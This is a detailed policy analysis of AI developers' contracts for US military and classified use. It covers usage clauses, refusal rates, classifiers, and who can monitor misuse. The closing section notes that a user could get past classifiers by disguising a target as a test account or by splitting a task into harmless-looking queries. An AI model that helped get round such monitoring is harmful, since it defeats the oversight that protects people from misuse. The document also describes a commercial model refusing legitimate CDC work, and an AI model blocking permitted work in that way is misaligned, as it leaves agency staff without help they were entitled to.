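Anthropic wrote in its announcement that Claude Gov had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, called the models "safe, reliable, and capable" in a press release that Nextgov/FCW quoted. The complaint made a similar claim nine months later.

None of these statements came with test results. Anthropic publishes reports on its commercial models, called system cards, that describe the tests and give scores. In the announcement, Anthropic did not link to a system card for Claude Gov or specify which tests it had run.

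A commercial model's system card would be a poor substitute for one for Claude Gov. Anthropic made Claude Gov refuse less, so the two models should score differently on any test that measures the kinds of refusals Anthropic changed. If they score the same, the test probably left out the relevant prompts. The two models can therefore undergo the same tests and still behave very differently.

In the complaint, Anthropic wrote that it had neither trained nor tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. It gave this as a reason for keeping the ban on that use, since it had no evidence that the model would be reliable enough.

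The Defense Department and outside cloud providers also run security tests and their own evaluations each time the department wants to deploy a new Claude model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise this process, but it responds to the department's feedback.

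These evaluations provide a check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. But they seem to focus on whether the model is secure and does the department's work well, so an evaluator might count refusals as faults and give a model excellent marks because it refuses almost nothing.

Secrecy partly explains the lack of published test results. Test prompts that contain classified information would have to stay classified, and perhaps the scores would too. According to the complaint, Anthropic worked with the Department of Energy in 2024 to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment, so it has experience with tests it can't fully publish.

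But a test of exploit writing doesn't need secret material. Anthropic could give the commercial Claude and Claude Gov the same requests about flaws in public software, with the automatic filters switched off, and publish how often each one agreed. If Claude Gov agreed much more often, that would show its training had made it more willing to do dangerous tasks as well as better at handling classified text.

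## What did OpenAI, Google and xAI agree to for classified use?

OpenAI agreed that the Defense Department may use its models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. Google reportedly agreed to much the same, and xAI probably did too. The known terms differ mainly in who controls the safeguards. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards, while Google reportedly must adjust its filters when the government asks.

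The evidence is much better for OpenAI than for Google or xAI. OpenAI has published extracts from its contract, and the government has released redacted contract papers in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Most of what outsiders know about Google's terms comes from one news report, which cited a person familiar with the deal. xAI's terms for classified use aren't public.

### The order for "any lawful use"

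An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, with no further limits set by the developer. In an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth's stated reason was that the department needed models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The clause removes only contractual limits. If the analyst who wants an exploit for a router in a foreign army's headquarters is working on a lawful operation, the developer has no contractual ground to object. But the model might still refuse to write the exploit, or a classifier might block the answer.

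Hegseth's only instruction about training in the memorandum was a ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. He gave no instructions about models that refuse dangerous requests.

Hegseth wanted officials to move quickly, and said they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means roughly how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He also wanted the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. That would leave little time for a developer to train and test a separate government version, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov.

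The clause was a sharp change from OpenAI's earlier terms. When the company won its first Pentagon agreement in June 2025, an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that all uses had to follow the company's usage policies, which banned using its models to develop or use weapons.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified use on 27 February 2026. The main account is OpenAI's post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day and updated on 2 March. The post quotes some of the contract and describes the rest.

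OpenAI names three red lines. The department may not use its models for mass surveillance inside the United States, for directing autonomous weapons, or for automating high-stakes decisions, as a "social credit" system would. The company says it protects these limits in four ways:

- The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI doesn't install them on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as drones.
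- OpenAI runs the safety stack, its name for the safeguards around a deployed model, and keeps "full discretion" over it. This includes running and updating classifiers. The company says it isn't supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".
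- The contract restricts some uses, and OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms.

A contract document dated 27 February supports part of the third point. OpenAI's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article describes engineers helping staff set up and use the system, but doesn't mention the safety researchers.

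The agreement drew immediate criticism. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by almost 300 per cent in the following days, and critics asked why the Pentagon would accept terms from OpenAI that it had just rejected from Anthropic, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*

On 2 March OpenAI announced two additions. The first bans intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including with personal data bought from companies. On the second, OpenAI said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services, and that supplying them would require a new agreement.

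The revised agreement was still unsigned on 3 March, according to Axios sources cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans later told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected the three red lines. His statement did not mention purchased data or the intelligence agencies.

### Which limits go beyond existing rules?

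Most of the contract wording OpenAI published on 28 February restates rules the department already had to follow. The additions of 2 March and the technical arrangements go beyond those rules.

| Subject | What OpenAI has published | Does it go beyond existing law and policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The system won't independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No |
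| High-stakes decisions | The system won't take over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | No |
| Private information in intelligence work | Handling must comply with the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and department directives | No |
| Domestic law enforcement | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws permit | No |
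| Surveillance of Americans | No deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased data | Probably |
| Defence intelligence agencies | No use without a new agreement | Yes, though OpenAI quotes no contract wording |
| Place of deployment | Cloud only | Yes |
| Safety stack | OpenAI decides how it works | Yes |

OpenAI's red lines and its contract differ most on weapons. The red line prohibits any use of its model to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract prohibits this only where existing rules require human control. If the department may lawfully let a weapon act without human control, this wording doesn't stop it from using OpenAI's model to direct that weapon.

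Some of those rules are also the department's own policies, which it can change. The January memorandum created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that aren't in statute. It is unclear whether the board could waive a rule about human control of weapons, but the memorandum doesn't list any exceptions.

OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen the terms. The published extract only partly supports this. It gives the date of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, but elsewhere it refers only to "applicable law" and "Department policy". Other parts of the contract may tie those rules to their current versions too.

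OpenAI also argues that its cloud-only agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the weapon itself. That seems right for a drone that has lost its connection. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a connected drone, so OpenAI would have to rely on its safety stack to prevent this.

The surveillance language of 2 March is a more substantial concession. US law has no general ban on government agencies buying personal data, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers, so the department is giving up something it could otherwise do when it promises not to track Americans with such data. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap. If a military unit buys location data to follow a foreign agent and also collects data on Americans living nearby, it can say it wasn't tracking them deliberately.

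The contract excludes intelligence agencies but not all intelligence work. An intelligence officer at a combatant command doesn't work for the NSA, for example, and the contract has a paragraph on intelligence activities, so its drafters expected some. Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 service for intelligence agencies presumably falls under separate contracts.

The Intercept concluded that the deal "ultimately allows for any uses the government deems legal". That is a fair reading of the February wording, but it leaves out the safety stack, with which OpenAI could in principle block a request that the contract permits. The published extracts don't cover what would happen then, or whether the department could claim that OpenAI had failed to deliver what it promised.

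### Looser wording in July

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its national security work in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI says the principles cover its existing agreement with the Defense Department. It also repeats the three red lines and describes them as consistent with the principles.

The principles are less strict about weapons. OpenAI opposes systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but it doesn't require a human decision on every action. It may be enough for people to make informed decisions in advance about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other limits on the system's use. Targeting work is "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of it need closer review. A weapon that selected its own targets within those limits might satisfy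 the principles but still violate the red line.

News reports can miss this difference. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the July principles bar the military from using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but that phrase comes from the accompanying post. The principles use the looser wording.

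The principles also state that OpenAI doesn't rule out offensive military operations. The company argues that the line between offence and defence depends on purpose and context, since the same capability can serve both. Dual-use requests from civilian security researchers raise the same problem.

OpenAI's terms therefore don't obviously prohibit the request from the analyst with the router. The contract permits her operation if it is lawful, and none of the three red lines concerns hacking. Whether she gets a working exploit depends on the model's training and the safety stack, and OpenAI hasn't published how either handles such a request.

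### "Minimal refusal rates"

A contract amendment released in September 2026 seemed to show how the Pentagon wanted OpenAI to train its models. The Intercept obtained the amendment, numbered P00003, through its lawsuit against the government and described it in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

The amendment expanded the 2025 prototype agreement. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It didn't specify what kinds of request the models should stop refusing. OpenAI and the government both signed a separate paper on 6 February, which indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

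The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version.

The Intercept then contacted OpenAI. Within hours of the confirmation, the lawyer told the site to disregard it because the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, suggested the document might have been a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was. He promised to explain how it came to be released but then stopped responding.

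Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the government would provide the "correct document", but did not say when. The government doesn't appear to have released it.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both issued denials. Evans said OpenAI "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" He said the Pentagon had proposed the wording and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI."

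The classified agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

### Three ways to read the record

OpenAI offers the simplest explanation, which is that the department wrote a draft, OpenAI struck out the definition, and officials later released the wrong file. A draft of the third amendment would have the number P00003, and the lawyer may have confirmed the draft only because the Pentagon had supplied it as final. But for this to be true, both the Pentagon's freedom-of-information staff and the lawyer must have missed the mistake.

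OpenAI may also have signed the wording on 6 February and then replaced it with the agreement of 27 February. This would explain the lawyer's first answer, the missing draft marking and Bliss's choice of the word "active". However, it would make OpenAI's denial false, and a false denial would have been a large risk because the signed version could still come out in the lawsuit.

The final contract may also express the same idea in different words. Both denials concern the phrase "minimal refusal rates", and the heading in the February agreement suggests that OpenAI still had to deliver Mission Models of some kind. A definition requiring models without "unnecessary refusals", for example, would be consistent with everything OpenAI and the Pentagon have said.

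OpenAI is probably right that it didn't sign the phrase. That is weak evidence of how often its classified models refuse, which matters more for judging the safeguards. Under all three readings, the department asked for models that rarely refuse.

Even if the phrase "minimal refusal rates" were in the contract, its meaning would be uncertain. Suppose analysts make 1,000 requests and the public model refuses 100, including 95 harmless ones that it rejects because the documents are marked Secret. OpenAI could reduce the refusals to five without making the model more willing to help with dangerous tasks, or to zero by removing every trained refusal. The phrase could describe either model.

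Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards" on the model. She may be right about what the Pentagon wanted, but the wording doesn't rule out safeguards, because a developer could combine a model that rarely refuses with strict classifiers and monitoring.

The Intercept makes a stronger argument, based on what the military would use the model for. The public version of ChatGPT declined a request to help rank targets for drone strikes. A military that wants help with targeting would need a model that accepts such requests, so fixing mistaken refusals of marked documents wouldn't be enough.

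OpenAI's replies do not rule out a model that refuses much less than the public one, provided that it still refuses what the red lines forbid. Evans said that the company's tools support legitimate national security work, "including vital cyber defense efforts", and refuse uses that cross the red lines. In February OpenAI wrote that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work.

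### Does Google have to adjust its filters?

Google probably agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose", but the claim comes from a single report. Google amended its existing Pentagon contract on 27 April 2026 to make Gemini available on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The Information reported the terms the next day, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

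Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that a source separately confirmed the permission for all lawful uses, but it credits The Information for the requirement about filters. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* also credits The Information, and says the contract "apparently" requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The requirement is therefore less well confirmed than the number of articles mentioning it suggests.

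It isn't publicly known whether Google can refuse a particular request, whether the duty extends to retraining Gemini, or which restrictions Google has loosened or removed. "Safety settings and filters" seems to refer more to classifiers and their thresholds than to what the model learned in training. If so, the government could have Google switch off a filter that blocks exploit code, but Gemini might still refuse to write it because of its training.

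Google asked for some limits before it signed. Host (2026) reported in *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* that in mid-April Google proposed contract language to keep Gemini from being used for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without a human in the loop. The proposal already allowed "all lawful uses".

Under the signed contract, as The Information quoted it, the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Contracts normally use "shall not" for a prohibition, and "should not" is closer to advice. The condition about human oversight could also apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would make mass surveillance acceptable with appropriate human oversight and control.

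Another passage says that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Critics in eWeek argued, in effect, that this makes the limits symbolic. They have a good case, because although Google can cite the sentence about surveillance and weapons if it objects, it has apparently agreed that it can't stop a lawful operation.

Google presented the deal as ordinary government work. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the company said it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of companies providing AI services for national security.

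Google turns down some military projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Google can limit what it builds this way, but once Gemini is on a classified network under an any-lawful-use clause, the Pentagon doesn't need Google's agreement for each new use.

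OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. If the reports are accurate, Google either didn't want the control over safeguards that OpenAI describes or couldn't get it.

### What is known about xAI?

Very little is known about xAI's terms. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Hegseth announced at SpaceX that the Pentagon planned to put Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. When SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, joined the Pentagon's agreements in May, SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that it was unclear which AI products the contracts covered.

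xAI probably accepted an any-lawful-use clause. Hegseth had ordered the department to include one in its AI contracts, and the department broke with Anthropic when that company insisted on exceptions. This is an inference from how the department treated other developers. It doesn't establish whether xAI has to adjust its filters, or whether Grok has any special safeguards on classified networks.

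### Are the oversight sections missing?

The Intercept's lawsuit has produced more than 400 pages of contract documents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February includes a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of that section's text. None of the documents released for Google or xAI has such a section.

This is weak evidence that Google and xAI agreed to less oversight. OpenAI's oversight section appears in its classified agreement, so it should be compared with Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks. The government had not yet released those when The Intercept published its report, so The Intercept had only documents from the two companies' 2025 prototype deals and later amendments.

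According to the papers, all four companies agreed to refine their models for problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on military operations and threats, and they would brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and likely future uses. With this information, a developer could learn which refusals hinder military work and train its model to stop making them.

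The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future models. Khlaaf called it a conflict of interest for companies to assess the dangers of their own products, and wanted independent assessments instead. The rationale in the contracts is that frontier developers have the clearest view of what is coming next. Both points can be true, since a developer knows its unreleased models best but has more reason than an outside assessor to play down their faults.

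Public procurement records contain no information about safeguards. HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, shows that OpenAI's prototype agreement was extended by a year, to June 2027. It lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, after a one-dollar increase, although the Pentagon announced it as worth $200 million.

OpenAI's full contract also remained private after the dispute over refusal rates, as TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* noted in September.

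### Did other developers rely on usage policies?

OpenAI defended its agreement by writing that other AI labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It named no companies in that passage, but it was obviously referring to Anthropic, because Claude was the only major chatbot approved for classified work at the time.

The court record from Anthropic's lawsuit largely supports OpenAI on this point, because Claude Gov's monitoring could not block anything. Apart from the usage policy, the main safeguard was the model's trained refusals.

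Soon after OpenAI announced its deal, the commentator thezvi gave a very different account in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. He wrote that Claude Gov was trained to refuse some requests, that classifiers could also reject requests, and that Anthropic engineers could monitor queries. He relied on public and private sources, and acknowledged that he hadn't seen the wording of Anthropic's original contract.

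His claim about classifiers conflicts with the court's account, which is more reliable, although he may have been describing another deployment of Claude Gov. His claim about refusals is better supported, because Anthropic said that Claude Gov refused less, which implies that it still refused some requests.

OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. This is doubtful for the contractual limits. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare even where the law might allow them, while OpenAI's weapons clause follows the department's existing rules. OpenAI's language on purchased data may be more specific than Anthropic's protection against surveillance, but Anthropic's full terms aren't available for comparison.

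OpenAI has a better case on technical safeguards. A safety stack that the developer runs and updates, and that can block requests, would be a stronger control than risk scores that the developer never sees. But the evidence that OpenAI has such control on the classified network comes mostly from OpenAI itself, and the government blacked out the contract section on system oversight, which is the section most likely to confirm it.

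## Is a security clearance what unlocks the looser safeguards?

A security clearance probably isn't what unlocks the looser safeguards. It lets a person onto a classified network, but it doesn't determine how the models there behave. Developers have loosened their rules for Defense Department staff on an unclassified platform, and Anthropic changed what Claude would do for public health officials because of the work they did. In each case the developer was dealing with a government agency, and the changes seem to have depended on the agency's mission, legal powers and contract.

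An analyst who uses a model on the Secret network has a clearance, works on a classified network, and belongs to an agency with legal powers and a contract that private citizens don't have. Any of these could explain why the model does more for her than for the public. To tell which ones matter, we need cases where one or two are missing.

### Evidence for the clearance and the network

The best evidence that a clearance is what unlocks the looser safeguards is Anthropic's June 2025 announcement of Claude Gov, which limited access to "those who operate in such classified environments". Nobody can log in to a classified network without a clearance, so everyone who used Claude Gov under that rule must have had one.

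A security clearance is not enough by itself, because the rule depends on where people work. A cleared engineer who spends all her time on unclassified projects wouldn't qualify for the looser safeguards. If she used the public version of Claude at home, she would get the same refusals as anyone else, because the model has no information about her clearance.

The looser safeguards have more to do with the network than with the clearance. Claude Gov's greater willingness to work with classified text makes sense only on a network meant for such text, and a developer's usual filters are hard to run on an isolated network.

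Anthropic's terms for government agencies banned malicious cyber operations in June 2024, but by January 2026 they allowed the Defense Department to conduct offensive ones. Anthropic had agreed to different terms. Neither the clearance nor the network explains the change, since analysts needed clearances to reach classified networks in both years.

Two developers can also have very different safeguards on networks of the same kind. Claude Gov's monitoring can't block a prompt, while OpenAI says it runs a safety stack that can. If the network determined the safeguards, the two developers' safeguards should be more alike.

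Anthropic's own clearance did not change its rules either. The Defense Department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while Anthropic's restrictions were in place, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and the company kept them afterwards.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, is the best test of the clearance theory because its users don't need a clearance, though many presumably hold one. The department unveiled it in December 2025 for more than three million military members, civilian employees and contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Its models are approved for Impact Level 5, so they handle only unclassified data.

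The Pentagon still wanted to use the models there for "all lawful uses". Google and xAI agreed and also removed some model-level restrictions, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). If so, the two companies changed how their models behaved as well as what their contracts allowed. Albergotti relied on unnamed people briefed on the matter and gave no examples of requests that the models had stopped refusing.

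Reports on OpenAI's terms seem to disagree. Albergotti wrote that OpenAI had accepted the clause but was offering the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, so it might still refuse some prompts. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, relaying a Reuters report, says the deal lifted many of the usual restrictions on use but left some safeguards in place.

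Both accounts could be right if Reuters was referring to OpenAI's usage policy. In that case, the department's agreement would let a planner ask ChatGPT for help with a task that the public policy forbids, but the model might still decline.

Both reports date from February, more than six months before the service opened as ChatGPT Mil on 31 August. The Pentagon called it "a familiar commercial experience" and "tailored to warfighter needs", Vincent reported. The department intends it for document-heavy work in areas such as planning and logistics, and one suggested use is filling out travel forms. The tailoring may consist of features for this kind of work, or OpenAI may have changed what the model refuses. Neither the Pentagon's description nor the February reports show which.

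OpenAI's terms may even have been stricter on classified networks than on GenAI.mil. Albergotti described a GenAI.mil deal in which OpenAI couldn't impose its own limits on how the department used ChatGPT. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks that it says has three red lines. If clearances earned users more freedom, GenAI.mil should have had the stricter terms. OpenAI may have since aligned the two agreements.

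Anthropic's negotiations over GenAI.mil are stronger evidence because they appear in a court record. In autumn 2025 the department would put Claude on the platform only if Anthropic dropped all usage restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two that later led to its break with the Pentagon.

A few months earlier, Anthropic had limited Claude Gov to people in classified environments. Now it was prepared to give the department nearly all the contractual freedom it wanted on an unclassified platform with millions of potential users. The court's account of the talks doesn't mention any request that users hold clearances.

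The talks were about contract terms, so they don't show that Anthropic would have offered GenAI.mil users a model that refuses less. It might have offered the commercial Claude with a looser usage policy, much as OpenAI reportedly did with ChatGPT. The two companies' deals are good evidence that a looser usage policy doesn't depend on clearances. Albergotti's unnamed sources on Google and xAI are the main evidence that looser model behaviour doesn't depend on clearances either.

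GenAI.mil's users work for the department or its contractors, so the department can identify and discipline them. That gives a developer some reassurance, but much less than a full background investigation of every user would.

### The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

In 2025, Claude's general commercial model refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The US District Court for the Northern District of California doesn't say what the staff had asked. A reasonable guess is that they asked about dangerous germs, since the CDC has to study them and there is good reason to limit what a public model says about them.

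The government raised the incident repeatedly in its case against Anthropic, apparently to show that the company's limits could interfere with an agency's work. But the court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or negligently, or was unhappy with the outcome.

Anthropic's head of public sector said in a declaration that the company had worked with the government and outside partners so that the CDC could use the model "in a manner appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise". The court listed this explanation, which doesn't mention clearances, among the undisputed facts.

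The court doesn't say what Anthropic changed. The company could have moved the CDC to a different model, relaxed a filter, or had a partner rewrite the standing instructions the model receives with each question. The phrase "enable use of the model" suggests that the CDC kept the same model with different settings, but the wording is too vague to confirm that.

It also isn't possible to work out how long CDC staff had to wait, because the court doesn't say when the refusals started. Anthropic said it had acted promptly, but an email in the court record describes the problem as only "almost resolved". The email is part of an exchange that began on 4 December 2025 between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

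They may not have benefited for long, because after President Trump's order of 27 February 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, announced that it was disabling its enterprise version of Claude. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration, also part of the department, told the news site NOTUS that there was no substitute for Claude "for serious scientific work" and that the agency had spent a year training its reviewers to write prompts.

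For civilian security researchers, the CDC is a closer precedent than Claude Gov. Its staff had a legitimate reason to ask questions that would look dangerous coming from an unknown member of the public, and Anthropic accepted that reason. The case shows that a user's role can justify looser safeguards without a clearance. But the CDC is a federal agency with a public mission, so the case doesn't show how a developer should check the role of somebody who works alone.

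### A deal for all three branches

The US District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's August 2025 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) as extending Claude Gov to all three branches of government. By that account, Claude Gov was limited to classified environments for about two months.

The court may have treated Claude Gov and the similarly named "Claude for Government" as one product, which weakens this evidence. The court also records that the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to "Claude for Government" in March 2026, but it doesn't explain whether that product used the Claude Gov models. If the agreement covered only a government edition of the commercial model, it would be little evidence of who could use a model that refuses less.

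The agreement also didn't last. GSA ended its government-wide contract with Anthropic after Trump's order, according to CNA's *Anthropic's case against the government*, an explainer based on the company's allegations.

The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Do users need a clearance? | Agreement with an agency? | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared analyst using the public Claude at home | No, though she has one | No | Standard |
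| Claude Gov at the Defense Department | Yes | Yes, through partners | Fewer refusals and a looser usage policy |
| ChatGPT on classified networks | Yes | Yes | All lawful purposes, with a safety stack that OpenAI says it controls |
| Gemini and Grok on GenAI.mil | No | Yes | All lawful uses, with some model-level restrictions removed, according to Albergotti |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | No | Yes | Looser usage terms; standard guardrails as of February, according to Albergotti |
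| Claude at the CDC | The court mentions no such requirement | Yes | Standard at first, then adjusted to the agency's work |

### What does the agency add?

An agency has legal powers that its staff don't have as private citizens. An analyst who breaks into a router at a foreign army's headquarters as part of a lawful military operation is doing her job. If she did the same thing from home on her own initiative, she would probably be committing a crime, even though her clearance would be the same.

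Anthropic gave a similar reason in its complaint against the government. It said its terms recognised the government's "unique needs and capabilities", such as analysing lawfully collected foreign intelligence. The company's published criteria for exceptions also concern an agency's legal powers and how it is overseen.

The Pentagon also bases its case on its mission. "We need the guardrails tuned for military applications," Michael told DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site. He argued that a company can't sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing the department's work. In remarks that Breaking Defense reported, he said that existing surveillance laws had "been run through the democratic process" and that the department already had many regulations on autonomy. He argues that the public should trust the department because the law constrains it, and this argument doesn't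 depend on users' security clearances.

Legal authority isn't sufficient either. CDC staff were presumably entitled to do their work all along, but the commercial model refused some of their prompts until Anthropic and its partners made changes. Somebody had to tell Anthropic about the problem, and Anthropic had to agree that the work was legitimate.

Bargaining power is probably part of the explanation too. The Pentagon is a very large customer, and it demanded the same clause from every developer. When Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the department cut ties with it. Google and xAI may have loosened their safeguards because they found the department's legal position convincing, or because they wanted the business. A civilian researcher can make the legal argument, at least for testing software with the owner's permission, but has far less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

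An agency-wide agreement can also loosen safeguards for people who have no reason to use the capabilities it makes available. Suppose a supply clerk on GenAI.mil asks for a program that breaks into a router. Some units in the department can lawfully do this, but the clerk isn't in one of them, so the clause on lawful uses doesn't cover the request. The model can't distinguish the clerk from a military hacker unless the platform provides the user's role. If the developer has removed the relevant restriction for the whole platform, the clerk could get the program.

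### The developer doesn't choose the users

None of these accounts describes a developer checking the individual users of its model on a government network. Anthropic's role at the Defense Department was to hand the model to the department or its main contractor, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. An analyst who uses the model may never have dealt with Anthropic.

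The government decides who can log in on both classified networks and GenAI.mil. The developer relies on the agency to pick suitable people and supervise them, unlike in the civilian schemes where the developer vets security professionals itself.

This arrangement has practical advantages. A developer couldn't realistically investigate three million people, and the government wouldn't want to give a private company a list of its intelligence analysts. The agency also has information the developer lacks, such as each person's job and whether a supervisor has approved an operation.

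A developer that relies on the agency can't count the clearance as its own check on misuse. It knows only that the agency gave each user an account. It doesn't see the investigator's findings or learn which users have had problems since.

### What a clearance predicts

Clearance investigators try to predict whether a person will be reliable with secrets, so they look at debts and foreign contacts, which could expose someone to bribery or pressure.

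Some of this is relevant to cyber tools. Someone who lies on the questionnaire is a bad candidate for access to either secrets or exploits, and a hacking conviction would presumably count against an applicant. A developer that knows its users have clearances therefore has some reason to think they are less likely than the general public to be criminals or foreign agents.

But the investigation doesn't test competence. An honest and discreet logistics officer could pass it without knowing how to handle an exploit safely. If he asked a model for a program to test one router and ran it against a whole network by mistake, he could shut down a hospital without revealing any secrets.

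A clearance also can't establish that someone will use a tool for a good purpose. An analyst could guard classified information for 20 years and then use a model to break into her former husband's email. She would have leaked nothing, and the clearance was never designed to prevent that kind of misuse.

A clearance requirement would also exclude many suitable people. A researcher in Brazil might have spent ten years finding flaws in routers and reporting them to the manufacturers. That record is better evidence of skill and good intentions than a clearance. But no American agency has a reason to sponsor him, so he can't apply for one.

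The secrecy system's need-to-know rule is closer to what a developer requires, because it concerns the task. If applied to a model, the rule would exclude the supply clerk. Anthropic used a similar test when it adjusted Claude to the CDC's mission, but it seems to have applied the test to the agency as a whole and left the CDC to decide which staff needed the model.

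## Who can see or stop misuse inside a classified network?

The agency that runs a classified network is best placed to see misuse of a model there, and it may be the only party that can stop it. Anthropic can neither see nor stop misuse once it has delivered Claude Gov. OpenAI says it can do both, but outsiders can't check this claim. The government monitors what people do on its classified computers, though few of its published rules mention AI prompts.

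### After Anthropic hands over the model

Anthropic can't see the Defense Department's prompts, and it can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model after deployment, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. If the analyst from the router example used Claude Gov to break into her former husband's email, the model might refuse. If it didn't, the monitoring would record a risk score that Anthropic would never see. Anthropic would learn of the misuse only if the agency, a contractor or a reporter told it, and could then only complain or decline to supply the next model.

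Anthropic sometimes hears about operations informally. Emil Michael said in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive, while talking to one of the department's software suppliers, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. He named neither the executive nor the operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about accuracy, legality or something else. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

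Michael nevertheless cited the question as one reason to treat Anthropic as a security risk. Other developers now have a reason not to ask.

### What would OpenAI's classifiers catch?

OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. If the classifiers work as described, they could block the analyst's request before she got an answer.

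Classifiers work best when the text of a request shows that it is misuse. A prompt asking for profiles of thousands of Americans from their location records is fairly easy to recognise. But if the analyst describes her former husband's email as a test account, the classifier cannot detect the lie. She could also split the job into several harmless-looking questions.

Weapons use is even harder to monitor. A model might produce a list of coordinates, and nothing in the text would show whether an officer checks the list before a drone fires. OpenAI's classifiers could therefore detect some violations of its red lines, but they can't establish that there were none, so "verify" is too strong a word.

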